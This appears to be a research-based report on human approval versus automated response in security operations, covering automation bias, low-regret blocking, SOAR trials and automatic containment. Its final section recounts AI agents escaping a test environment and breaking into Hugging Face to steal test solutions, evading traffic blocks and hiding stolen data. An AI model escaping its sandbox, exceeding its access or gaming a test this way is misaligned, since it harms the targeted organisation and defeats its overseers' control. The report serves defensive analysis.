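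Fatigue is harder to measure. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring it as the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift, but their evidence that accuracy falls under constant false positives is what analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues in interviews. Participants in Layman and Roden's experiment decided faster as they went on, which could reflect either practice or tiredness. The two groups reported similar workloads. The sessions lasted about an hour, too short to show what happens towards the end of an eight-hour shift.

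### When the software also gives a verdict

In the alert triage experiments described so far, participants received alerts without a recommended verdict. When software also recommends a verdict, an analyst may accept it without checking enough, a tendency called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for vulnerabilities in code, reviews the research on this bias in people and distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving the isolation of a harmless laptop. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

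Reviewing only the alerts a tool flags does little to catch the threats it misses. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a product that closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts review only those it flags as malicious. The agent in the trials detected 80% of malicious emails. At that rate, the product would close one in five malicious emails before an analyst saw them.

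AI-written summaries can cause the same problem. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that Kramer and colleagues ran with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. When a language model wrote summaries without human help, it often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. An analyst who reads only the summary can catch some of the errors but cannot tell what is missing.

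*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) found that analysts made little use of a tool that explained a model's verdicts, and that their decisions did not become more accurate after it was introduced. Designers often hope that such explanations will help people decide when to trust a verdict. The researchers gave the tool to a working team of 11 analysts at a large company, where a model was already classifying suspicious files as malicious or benign. It listed the features of the file that had most influenced the model, with red bars for those pointing towards malware and green bars for those pointing away from it. To measure its effect, the researchers compared logs of the analysts' decisions from before and after it arrived.

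The team's normal work explains some of this. The model's verdict appeared in the main incident system, but the explanation was in a separate application. The features were technical model inputs that did not always correspond to anything an analyst would look for. Other tools had already dealt with the easy malware, so the analysts got the difficult files, often with contradictory predictions from different detectors. Because so few people opened the explanations, the study is better evidence about whether analysts will use such a tool than about whether reading an explanation improves their decisions.

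Hahn and colleagues had more success with adoption. Two of their researchers spent six months inside a multinational company's SOC and developed language-model tools with its analysts, who were sceptical at first but came to use them regularly. However, regular use does not necessarily make analysts better at catching a tool's mistakes.

In an earlier study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues, a broader group of participants often agreed with the AI whatever the explanation showed. The researchers describe security analysts, by contrast, as highly sceptical of automated tools. Results from the general public may therefore overestimate how readily analysts accept bad advice and underestimate how often they ignore good advice.

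That caution applies to the recent experiments in which the AI was sometimes wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, of which it had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had got right. On those it had got wrong, where it most needed correcting, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The paper interprets this as over-reliance, but people did no worse on those questions with the AI's answers than without them.

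The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. An approval screen in a SOC can also make disagreeing more work than agreeing, because an analyst can agree with one click but may need 15 minutes of checking logs to disagree.

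According to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. In a SOC, a link to the log entry that shows a password theft would probably meet that condition better than a chart of model features. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. In the finance case, however, the analyst would then have to do the 15-minute investigation without the AI, losing most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

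## Scripted responses and the rule for acting without approval

Letting software act immediately can be safer than waiting for approval, as long as its mistakes do little damage. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) based a method for SOAR playbooks on this idea. The method is part of Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense, a security automation framework. APL developed it with sponsorship from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

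The method deals with indicators of compromise, which are internet addresses, domain names and files that someone has linked to an attack. If ransomware at one bank contacts a domain, that bank can report it, and other banks can block the domain before the same attacker reaches them. But the report may be wrong, and a bank that blocks a domain its payment system depends on will cause an outage.

### Blocking what nobody uses

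Frick (2021), in *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators*, calls an automatic action "low-regret" if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations, whether or not the intelligence behind it is correct. An action that might disrupt operations is "high-regret". An organisation can block a domain without first proving that it is malicious, if it is confident that the block would do no harm. This saves a lot of time. According to Frick (2021), in *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage*, proving that an indicator is malicious often takes longer than the attacker keeps using it.

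The filtering starts at the organisation that runs the feed, typically an information-sharing centre for one industry or for local governments. Its software picks out indicators that arrived in a suspicious context, such as alongside a malware signature. It then removes any on an "allow list" of resources that members depend on, such as search engines, and runs quick checks on the rest, such as whether a domain is newly registered and so unlikely to be critical to anyone's business. Members receive the indicators that pass in a machine-readable format, with the reasons attached. Analysts study the others and can resubmit any with a tag marking it as malicious.

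Each member's SOAR platform then applies its own checks:

1. It discards indicators that local rules identify as false positives.
2. It checks whether the organisation's existing tools already block the indicator.
3. It compares the indicator with the organisation's own allow list and sends any match to an analyst.
4. It searches for any sign that a user or program in the organisation has ever accessed the address, site or file. If it finds none, it blocks the indicator.
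5. It checks the remaining indicators against logs, reputation services and local policy. It blocks those that meet the organisation's threshold and sends the others to an analyst.
6. It keeps a record of the blocks, so that analysts can review them and undo any that turn out to be a problem.

The analyst supervises every automatic block without having to approve it first (on the loop) and must approve all other blocks before they happen (in the loop). In an earlier pilot, APL found that up to 99% of the indicators that were not false positives could pass the fourth check.

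That check is much better suited to preventing attacks than to responding to them. In the finance case, the laptop contacted a server that no computer in the company had contacted before. If the server's address had arrived in the feed the previous day, the playbook would have blocked it without approval. Once the laptop had made contact, the same search would find a match, and the decision might go to an analyst. The indicators waiting for an analyst therefore include those most likely to reveal an attack in progress.

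### What the pilots measured

APL tried the approach in 2018 with three financial institutions and the sharing centre for their industry. Frick (2018), in *IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results*, compares the time per indicator with the manual process:

| Stage | By hand | Automated, with human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the indicator | 5 h 49 min | 1 min |
| Start the response | 4 h | 3 min |
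| Block it and close the ticket | 10 min | 3 h 3 min |
| Total | 9 h 59 min | 3 h 7 min |

The last stage took 18 times as long with automation as without it. The pilot required a person to approve and close every indicator, and finished tickets waited about three hours for someone to do this. In the manual process, the main wait was probably earlier, in the four hours before anyone started the response. Automation did the preparatory work immediately and moved the queue to the end, where approval accounted for about 96% of the remaining time. The totals are approximate because the slides label all the times as averages but elsewhere give the 5 hours 49 minutes as a median.

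A later one-year pilot involved four US states, Maricopa County in Arizona, and the information-sharing centre for state and local governments. CISA's *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response* reports that the time from first identifying an indicator to blocking it fell from an average of three days to about three minutes. WorkScoop's *Automated cyberthreat intelligence pilot reduced states’ response times to minutes* reports that it took about eight hours when software did the work but people still approved it.

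Automating everything except the approval therefore saved 64 of the 72 hours, and removing the approval saved nearly all of the remaining eight. An organisation that still does everything by hand has most to gain from automating the preparation, but one that has already automated it can barely get faster without changing its approval process.

All these figures come from organisations that funded, ran or hosted the pilot, and those organisations disagree about the starting point. CISA describes three days as the average, whereas the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that operates the sharing centre, told WorkScoop that manual blocking could often take "as long as three days". If three days was the slow end of the range, the typical saving was smaller. The three minutes also cannot be compared with Capita's 58 hours, because the pilot timed how long it took to block outside addresses,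 not to contain an intruder.

The pilot's other headline number is harder to interpret. Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* reports that one state blocked 270,000 attacks on the day their source was first observed, and half a million over several days, but doesn't define an attack. If every blocked connection counted, a single machine scanning the state's network could account for thousands.

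The published accounts do not include the number of blocks that hit something harmless, which would be a more useful figure. Frick reports that organisations found it more efficient to review the automation's performance and fix problems than to check every indicator beforehand. This suggests that wrongful blocks were uncommon or easy to reverse, but it is hard to tell which without a count.

### Six SOAR tools in a test network

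Blocking an unused address is about the easiest action to automate. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested SOAR tools on more varied work. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, Rice and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests, which the researchers believe were the first hands-on user study of such tools. The US Navy funded the study as the final round of a competition, with $750,000 for the winning tool.

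Of the 24 participants, 21 were Navy analysts from four SOCs and three were laboratory staff. Their experience ranged from five months to 21 years, and nine had never used a SOAR tool. They worked in a simulated company network of about 50 virtual machines, with a SIEM, EDR software and a ticketing system. Six vendors each had 13 working days to prepare and install a commercial product, write its playbooks and produce training material.

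Participants followed written procedures for five kinds of task:

- They investigated alerts about network intrusions and listed the affected machines.
- They triaged suspicious files.
- They examined the more worrying files in a sandbox, an isolated system for running malware safely.
- They wrote reports on the activity of a particular internet address.
- They shared a finished report with a colleague at another SOC.

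A script recorded the active window each second, so the researchers could measure the time taken and count the switches between windows. Frequent switching matters because an analyst has to remember what one tool showed while searching in another. The researchers also graded each ticket, the written record of a case, against a model answer.

Four of the six SOAR tools reduced both average investigation time and the number of window switches. The other two did about as well as working without a SOAR tool. But tickets were less accurate and complete with each of the six tools than without one. The tools filled in some fields automatically, but the same tool might complete a field in one investigation and leave it empty in the next.

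Automation produced the clearest gain in file triage, which took about 15 minutes by hand and became almost instantaneous. Under the written procedure, the analyst took a file from the EDR software, submitted it to VirusTotal, a website that combines the verdicts of many antivirus products, and classified it by its score. This was mostly copying and looking up and required very little judgement, so software could do it. Intrusion alerts took about an hour by hand, and software could not finish them in the same way because analysts had to work out what an alert meant and whether it was true.

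The poorer tickets are a warning for any SOC that plans to put its analysts on the loop, because an analyst who reviews an action afterwards depends on the record of why the software took it. If the record is incomplete, the analyst has to repeat part of the investigation or trust the result. However, ticket quality is a measure of documentation, not of whether the decision was right, and Bridges and colleagues thought better configuration would probably fix much of the problem.

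Before the tests, analysts rated automation the most desirable feature of a SOAR tool. Afterwards, several worried about having too much of it, and one said, "We need to review tickets before closing it out". Analysts praised the fastest tool for its automation but also complained that it automated too much, and they gave it middling ratings. Their favourite tool was mediocre on speed and much worse on tickets. Across the study, preference and performance had a slight negative correlation, so a SOC that lets its analysts choose a tool by preference may not get the most effective one.

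Because many playbooks rely on outside services, the researchers also cut the internet connection and triggered a malware playbook in each tool. One tool finished and warned that some queries had failed. Three stalled, and a cloud-based tool could not start. The sixth finished but produced an incorrect result, which is the most dangerous outcome if the playbook's last step is an action taken without approval.

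The speed results show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. Only six of the 68 tests took place without a SOAR tool, and the paper converts times to a scale from 0 to 1 rather than giving an overall saving in minutes. Most participants tried two or three tools and may have improved with practice. The short installation time probably also made the tools look worse than they would after months of adjustment in a real SOC.

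### When acting at once is cheaper

The low-regret method is a special case of a more general calculation. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real. If it is real, waiting for approval causes an expected loss *L*, because the attacker keeps working. If it is false, acting at once causes a loss *C*, because someone cannot use a harmless machine. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right.

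Acting at once costs *C* if the alert is false and nothing extra if it is real, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Waiting costs *L* if the alert is real and nothing if it is false, because the reviewer dismisses it, so its expected cost is pL. The disruption from isolating a machine that really is compromised drops out, because both options end with that isolation. Acting at once is cheaper when

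(1 − p)C < pL

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

The costs below are invented. A domain controller is a server that checks log-ins for a whole section of the network, so disconnecting it by mistake can stop hundreds of people working.

| Machine | Cost of acting wrongly (C) | Loss from waiting (L) | Act at once if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | £200 | £5,000 | About 4% |
| Domain controller | £50,000 | £20,000 | About 71% |

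On these figures, software should isolate a laptop immediately even if 19 out of 20 such alerts are false, because 19 wrongful isolations cost £3,800, less than the £5,000 lost by waiting on the one real attack.

In the earlier example of a detector with 1,009 alerts a day, about 0.9% were real, so an average alert would not justify isolating either machine. The narrow trigger was right three times out of four, which is enough to justify isolating either. For a laptop, acting costs an average of £50 per alert and waiting costs £3,750. For a domain controller, the averages are £12,500 and £15,000, so a modest error in any of the estimates would be enough to reverse the decision.

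The formula also explains why low-regret blocking can ignore whether an indicator is correct. Blocking an address that nobody uses has a *C* close to zero, so the threshold is also close to zero and almost any suspicion is enough. But the triage method also treats an indicator as low-regret if trusted analysts have confirmed it is malicious. Confirmation raises *p* without lowering *C*. If attackers take over a supplier's website, the site is malicious, but blocking it may still stop the company from placing orders.

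In *Low-Regret Response Actions*, Watson and Hancock (2018) used a matrix to assess benefit and regret separately. Security products already respond automatically when a risk is well understood and the response is safe, as when antivirus software deletes known malware. Watson and Hancock thought the best place to add automation was where the risk is unconfirmed but the response is equally safe. For serious risks where the response could cause major disruption, they called for human oversight and interim protection. When the risk is unconfirmed and the response is disruptive, they recommended investigating until the case fits elsewhere in the matrix.

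The probability *p* is hard to estimate. A severity label such as "high" is not a probability. A SOC can estimate *p* from the share of past alerts from the same rule, on the same type of machine, that turned out to be real, but its analysts will have misjudged some of them. For a domain controller, there may be only a handful of past alerts.

### Reversals, empty night shifts and mistaken reviewers

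*C* depends on how long a wrongful isolation lasts. Suppose the £50,000 for the domain controller comes from five hours offline at £10,000 an hour. If the SOC notices the mistake and reconnects the server within half an hour, *C* falls to £5,000 and the threshold drops from 71% to 20%. Being able to reverse the isolation reduces *C* only if somebody is watching for mistakes, which is a practical reason to keep an analyst on the loop. A milder action can also reduce *C*. Blocking the server's connection to one suspicious address keeps log-ins working, although it may stop less of the attack.

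An overnight queue raises *L*. Suppose nobody is on duty for ten hours, and the longer wait increases the expected loss for the domain controller from £20,000 to £200,000. If *C* stayed at £50,000, the threshold would fall to 20%. But *C* may rise too, because nobody is there to reverse a wrongful isolation. If the organisation works through the night, ten hours offline cost £100,000, and the threshold is 33%.

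Office laptops suit automatic isolation better at night, because their owners are asleep and *C* stays at about £200. If *L* also rises tenfold, to £50,000, the threshold is only 0.4%. Even the average alert from the 1,009-a-day detector is more likely than that to be real. But isolating a laptop on every alert would disconnect roughly 400 uncompromised laptops in ten hours, if each alert concerned a different machine. The help desk could not reconnect them all by 9 a.m., so the cost per laptop would no longer be £200. A playbook therefore needs a limit on how many machines it can isolate before a person has to review the alerts.

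Reviewers also make mistakes, and refusing a correct isolation usually costs more than delaying it, because the attack continues. Let *D* be that larger loss, *s* the share of real attacks that the reviewer recognises, and *r* the share of false alerts that they correctly reject. Acting at once is then cheaper when

p > rC / (rC + sL + (1 − s)D)

The Eindhoven interns who worked without a set process recognised 66% of the alerts that needed escalation and dismissed 95% of the harmless ones. If the reviewer is that accurate and *D* is £200,000, the daytime threshold for the domain controller falls from 71% to about 37%. The interns who followed the process recognised 89% of those needing escalation, which gives a threshold of about 54%. Real approvers for a domain controller would be more senior and probably more accurate, but the more attacks they missed, the lower the threshold for acting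 without approval would be.

This result holds only if the compromised machines stay isolated. If the same unreliable reviewer checks each case afterwards and mistakenly reconnects a third of them, those attacks go ahead whether review comes before or after isolation. Acting first then avoids the £20,000 loss only for the 66% of attacks that the reviewer recognises, and the threshold rises to about 78%, higher than with a perfect reviewer. A SOC that distrusts its reviewers therefore gains little by having them review cases after the action instead of before it, unless it also makes mistaken reconnections less likely. It could require a second opinion before anyone reconnects an important server, but that would keep harmless servers offline for longer, which raises *C* again.

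### What the government guidance leaves to people

CISA has since archived Frick's response paper, and the paper's web page, *Applying Low Regret Methodology for Response to Indicators White Paper*, now carries a notice that archived material may not reflect current policy. In 2025, ASD's ACSC published newer guidance on SIEM and SOAR platforms with CISA and other agencies. It contains no numerical threshold for acting without approval and leaves each organisation to decide which responses to automate.

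The agencies name the people who should make that decision. Security specialists identify which parts of a response to automate, and platform engineers design the automation. Developers work out how it might affect software built in-house, and lawyers or risk specialists consider the regulatory consequences. Most of this work is estimating *C*. It is sensible to involve several professions because a SOC analyst may be good at judging whether an alert is real without knowing which payments stop if a particular server goes offline.

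In the guidance, the agencies also state that a SOAR platform "will never replace human incident responders". They want software to take over some incident response actions, partly to match attackers who automate their own work, so that staff can concentrate on complex and valuable problems. Watson and Hancock similarly left sensitive and critical systems to people. The threshold formula supports this for the domain controller in the example, but the reason is the harm a mistake would do rather than any special quality of human judgement. If a SOC could reconnect that server quickly and its detection rule proved right 95% of the time, isolating it at once would be the better choice under the formula.

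People also have to keep the formula's inputs accurate. The agencies advise spending at least several weeks establishing a baseline of normal network activity, then updating it as machines and habits change. They warn that a failed query often returns no report, which staff can mistake for a query that found nothing.

A SOAR playbook that follows the low-regret method blocks an address automatically if a search finds that nobody in the organisation has used it. If the search fails, or if some servers do not send their logs to the SIEM, an essential supplier's address can look unused, and the playbook then treats a harmful block as harmless. The playbook should confirm that the search ran and covered the important systems before it acts on an empty result.

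ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend regular exercises with known attack techniques to check that the SIEM raises the right alerts and the SOAR platform responds as intended. The Oak Ridge results suggest adding failures to those exercises, such as cutting off an outside service before a playbook starts. Stopping the playbook to get help delays the response, but continuing with missing evidence may result in isolating the wrong machine.

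## Containment first, review afterwards

Blocking an address that nobody uses disrupts almost nothing, but containing an intruder usually means cutting off a computer or an account that an employee needs. Microsoft's Defender XDR (extended detection and response) has a feature called automatic attack disruption that does this without waiting for approval. Defender XDR combines alerts from Microsoft's separate security tools for computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications. If the combined evidence strongly indicates an attack in progress, the software contains the affected computer or account, and analysts review the case afterwards.

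### How separate signals become a finding

Microsoft argues that ransomware attacks move too fast to wait for approval before acting. *Automatic disruption of Ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender*, a Microsoft post republished by D365 Hub, gives the example of an attacker who gained higher privileges and deployed ransomware to critical data. Microsoft considered a manual response "near impossible" in the time available. Its software would contain the computer spreading the ransomware and disable the compromised account.

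Microsoft acknowledged in the same post that customers may hesitate to allow this. It said the feature relies on "high-fidelity" signals and on what its researchers learn from investigating thousands of incidents. Microsoft adds in its documentation that these investigations help it monitor signal quality. But "high-fidelity" is the company's description of its own product, and the term doesn't specify the probability that an attack is real.

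Signals from different tools can help because several pieces of weak evidence may add up to strong evidence. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 laptops is under attack, and that each of three signals is 20 times as likely on an attacked laptop as on a healthy one. The signals are a suspicious email attachment, a login from an unfamiliar place and a burst of changed files. Each one multiplies the odds of an attack by 20:

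| Signals seen | Chance that the laptop is under attack |
|---|---|
| None of the three | About 0.1% |
| One | 2% |
| Two | 29% |
| All three | 89% |

The numbers are invented, and the multiplication is valid only if harmless causes set off the signals independently. An administrator who logs in remotely to move an employee's files to a new folder could trigger the second and third signals together. In that case the third signal adds little evidence to the second, and software that treats them as independent will overestimate the chance of an attack.

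Collecting more evidence also takes time. If the attachment arrives at 09:00 and the files don't start changing until 09:25, the software reaches 89% only after the damage has begun. With a lower threshold, the software would stop this attack sooner but also contain more healthy laptops. An attack that triggers only one signal may never reach the threshold, so its alert still has to wait for an analyst.

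The software can combine only the signals it receives. According to Microsoft's setup guide, a customer needs the cloud application product to detect attacks that depend on that product's signals, and Defender for Endpoint, the company's EDR software, to contain a device automatically. A customer with only some of these products will therefore detect fewer attacks and have fewer ways to stop them.

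### Containing a device or an account

The software contains a device by blocking communication to and from it, and disables a user by suspending the compromised account so that the attacker can no longer use it. For an account on the customer's own Active Directory servers, suspension works only if the customer has installed Microsoft's sensor on the relevant domain controller and the sensor has permission to suspend the account.

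These actions stop different parts of an attack. In the finance case, containing the laptop would cut off the malicious script, but an attacker who had already stolen the employee's password could use it elsewhere. Disabling the account would prevent that but leave the script running on the laptop. At Capita, the attacker had already moved to another account, so quarantining the laptop was no longer enough.

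User containment is a milder action. The security practitioner Appel explains that other protected computers then refuse the kinds of connection attackers commonly use with the affected account, such as remote desktop sessions, while allowing legitimate traffic. The software can also end remote desktop sessions that are already open. This may disrupt the employee's work less than losing the whole account.

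Microsoft has since added more actions. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes containment of suspicious internet addresses and more selective containment of critical machines, based on their role. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reported that the company was also previewing automatic device isolation in May 2026. It included a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, that an attacker could under some conditions use the new function to disable every user account.

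Microsoft says in its documentation for small businesses that containment starts "immediately" after the software detects a human-operated attack on a device. This counts time from detection. If the laptop in the example above went offline at 09:26, a vendor could truthfully advertise containment in one minute, even though the attacker would have had 26 minutes.

### What the analyst sees, and what silence does

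The analyst opens an incident that the software has already acted on. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the incident has an "Attack Disruption" tag and a second tag for the type of threat, such as ransomware. The page has a notice under the title that the software disrupted the attack, and labels mark the suspended users and contained devices. A graph shows how the affected machines and accounts are connected. Analysts who subscribe to incident emails see the tags there too.

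To undo an action, the analyst selects the device or account and releases it. The product lists actions in its Action center, and analysts can query past containments. Microsoft says customers can release an asset after they have dealt with the risk and completed the investigation. This is sensible for a compromised laptop, but the owner of a healthy one has to wait for an analyst to finish investigating.

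If the analyst does nothing, the employee stays disconnected, as would have happened at Capita if isolation had been pre-authorised. Employees are likely to phone the help desk when this happens, whereas an attacker who is still connected has good reason to avoid notice. A SOC may therefore learn about a wrongful containment sooner than about a missed attack.

Another program can also undo a containment without anyone reviewing it. The setup guide warns about scripts that regularly check that every current employee has an active account. If the attacker has taken over a current employee's account, such a script could re-enable it during the attack. The incident record would show that the software had disabled the account, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that it was still disabled.

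Customers can exclude device groups from automatic containment by setting them to "no automated response". Microsoft discourages this and recommends limiting it to a small number of devices. An older version of Microsoft's guide also describes excluding individual user accounts.

The obvious candidates for exclusion are the systems and accounts that would cause the most disruption if disabled, such as a domain controller or the account that runs a payment system. Attackers also want to control these, so each exclusion removes automatic protection from a valuable target. Excluding a system is reasonable if someone is always available to respond to its alerts, but if nobody is on duty at night, an attack on it can continue until morning. The selective containment that Petri describes may be better, because it could block part of an attack without taking the whole machine offline.

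### Comparing approval with autonomy

Some companies let customers choose whether responses need approval. Darktrace, a British security company, has a human-confirmation mode, in which a person has to approve each action, and an autonomous mode, in which the software acts by itself. Sophos, another British company, monitors customers' systems as a service and lets them choose a response mode, which determines how much it may do without consulting them.

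Containment times from customers in each mode would offer the closest thing to a direct comparison of human approval with autonomy. No such comparison seems to have been published for either company, and it would be hard to interpret because customers choose their own mode.

Suppose that customers who require approval have staff on duty for only half of their alerts. Staff approve an action in 20 minutes on average, but alerts that arrive when no one is on duty wait eight hours, so the average delay is 250 minutes. If customers who allow autonomous containment wait one minute, autonomy appears to save more than four hours. But most of that difference comes from unstaffed nights, so a company with someone on duty around the clock would save only 19 minutes by switching.

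Other differences between customers could make autonomy look better or worse than it is. Companies that choose autonomy may have better records of which machines are critical, which would speed up their investigations as well as their containment. Or they may choose it because they have few security staff, which would slow down everything the software doesn't do. Customers may also allow automatic action on laptops but require approval for servers, in which case comparing the modes would partly mean comparing laptops with servers.

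Microsoft lets customers choose a remediation level for each group of devices, which determines whether certain clean-up actions need approval. According to the setup guide, attack disruption acts without manual approval even at the "semi" automation level, although the name suggests that a human must confirm actions. An analyst might therefore have to approve the removal of a malicious file from a laptop that the software has already taken offline. A study that classed customers at this level as requiring approval would underestimate how much time autonomy saves.

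A vendor could avoid most of these problems by looking only at customers in approval mode. The software records when it proposed each action and when someone approved it. The time between the two is the approval delay for that incident, so the vendor doesn't need to compare one customer with another. In the finance case, the delay was 25 minutes.

The vendor would also have to count requests that nobody answered. If people approve 90 actions after ten minutes each and never respond to another ten, the average approval time is ten minutes, even though one attack in ten continued unchecked. Following up refusals would be just as important, since some would have protected healthy machines and others would have let attackers continue.

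The state and local government pilot, which gave times for blocking both with and without approval, came closer to this than the commercial products do. But blocking an outside address is a much easier decision than disabling an employee's account, which a person might reasonably take longer to decide.

### How long an attacker needs

An approval delay matters only if the attacker can do harm during it. The best-known measure of attackers' speed is breakout time, which comes from CrowdStrike, a company that sells products promising a faster response. The ICO cited an average of just under two hours in the Capita case, but that figure does not show how fast attackers are today.

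Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, also measures hand-off time. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then pass their access to another group, which may deploy ransomware. Hand-off time runs from the first break-in to when the second group takes over. It can be very short, and the attack may still be confined to one machine when the hand-off happens. A SOC therefore can't assume that a minor-looking infection will stay minor for a few days.

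Neither an average nor a record tells a SOC how many attacks it could stop in time. Suppose that a SOC takes an hour to contain an intrusion, and consider two invented sets of ten attacks:

| | Breakout times | Average | Attacks contained before breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | One attack at 2 minutes, nine at 120 | 108 minutes | 9 of 10 |
| Second set | Five attacks at 15 minutes, five at 201 | 108 minutes | 5 of 10 |

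The average breakout time is the same in both sets, but the SOC would stop almost twice as many attacks in the first, even though that set includes the fastest attack, at two minutes. Companies that sell automation have a commercial reason to quote the fastest attack, but buyers would learn more from the share of attacks that break out within 15 minutes, an hour and four hours.

AI agents may shorten these times. According to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, the security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion on 10 May 2026 in which an AI agent appeared to run everything after the initial break-in. Less than an hour passed between the break-in and the theft of a database. This is a single case, and the figure is the time to data theft rather than to breakout. Still, a SOC that met a one-hour response target like Capita's could be too late to stop such a theft.

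Such attacks did not yet account for most of the incidents that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* cites Mandiant's conclusion that most intrusions still resulted from human and systemic failures, and that 2025 was not the year when breaches came directly from AI.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was already using AI to triage its alerts when AI agents attacked it in July 2026. The agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from an environment where it was testing their ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. The agents got in through the software that processes uploaded datasets, then used stolen credentials to move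 through the company's internal systems.

Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a detailed reconstruction, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Together with later accounts, they establish what the agents did much more precisely than what the defenders did:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, 02:28 | First recorded action by the agents, outside Hugging Face |
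| Saturday 11 July, 22:43 | The agents gain administrator access to several groups of internal servers |
| No time in the disclosure | AI triage flags the compromise |
| No time in the disclosure | Staff recognise the attack |
| Monday 13 July, 13:37 | The agents run their last commands |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded activity, after the security team has cut off network access |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
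| Monday 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and learns that it already has |

The campaign lasted about four and a half days. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to the company, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They were busiest on the Saturday, carrying out 7,677 of about 17,600 recorded actions, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports.

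According to Breached.Company (2026), reports published in August corrected the early description of the attacker as a single agent acting over one weekend. The separate reports came from OpenAI, the software company JFrog, and a joint investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. These corrections do not establish when the defenders at Hugging Face first had enough evidence to act.

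#### When the alert came, and when people understood it

Accounts of the detection partly conflict. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI triage with correlating signals from its security tools and flagging the compromise. Tech Trenches also reports that the system correlated the signals, but says it then failed to alert the on-call team. Noze reports that several security tools raised signals, but that nothing correlated them properly and their criticality stayed too low. The accounts may describe different moments in the attack, but Tech Trenches and noze both describe a failure to turn the evidence into an urgent alert.

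Individual signals were also weak. SANS says the attack's early reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. Combining signals should help in such cases, provided the combined finding reaches a person or triggers a response.

In its disclosure, published on a Thursday, Hugging Face said it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". If "this week" began on Monday 13 July, staff probably recognised the attack between midnight and 14:14 UTC that day, because they had cut off the agents by 14:14. But the company may not have chosen its words so carefully in a short public statement, so staff could also have recognised the attack on the Sunday.

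The time of containment is clearer. The agents' last commands ran at 13:37, and Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) places the final record at 14:14, after the security team had cut off access. It also describes the agents trying to get round blocks on outgoing traffic earlier that day. If the responders imposed those blocks during the attack, containment began before 13:37. The containment date in Tech Trenches, 16 July, doesn't fit the activity record and is the date of the public disclosure.

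Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the breach itself, before OpenAI made contact. The agents had accessed records of search queries and five datasets connected with the test, but Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets.

#### Whether approval would have been too slow

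The agents gained administrator access to several groups of servers just under 13 hours after they first ran code on a Hugging Face server, according to a summary of an OpenAI presentation in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). That is slow compared with CrowdStrike's average breakout time, although the two figures measure different things. If an early alert had reached someone, they could have spent an hour investigating and another getting approval, and still had most of the 13 hours left to stop the agents.

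The attack is therefore only weak evidence that human approval is too slow against AI agents. As at Capita, no published timeline shows anyone recommending containment and then waiting for permission. The more obvious problem was that the evidence did not reach the right people over a weekend.

Containment became harder once the agents gained administrator access, about 39 hours before their last commands. Rebuilding one server would no longer have removed them, because they held credentials that worked on others. The responders needed to know which credentials to revoke, but noze reports that a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The team could read the rest only after working out how the agents had disguised their data.

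An automatic rule could have isolated the first server without any of that knowledge. Doing so would probably have interrupted dataset processing, which is easier to reverse than a company-wide credential reset. Whether such a rule would have been worthwhile also depends on how often the AI triage flags harmless activity, which the disclosure does not give. Microsoft's product might not have helped, because it can act only on systems that the customer has connected to it. Its support for actions in Amazon's cloud, for example, was still in preview in June 2026.

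Hugging Face also used language models to investigate, running them over more than 17,000 recorded events. It estimated that the models did in hours what would usually take days, but gave no comparison with a human team. SANS notes that the records were full of the agents' own commentary and test code that resembled malware, so someone still had to separate real damage from misleading traces.

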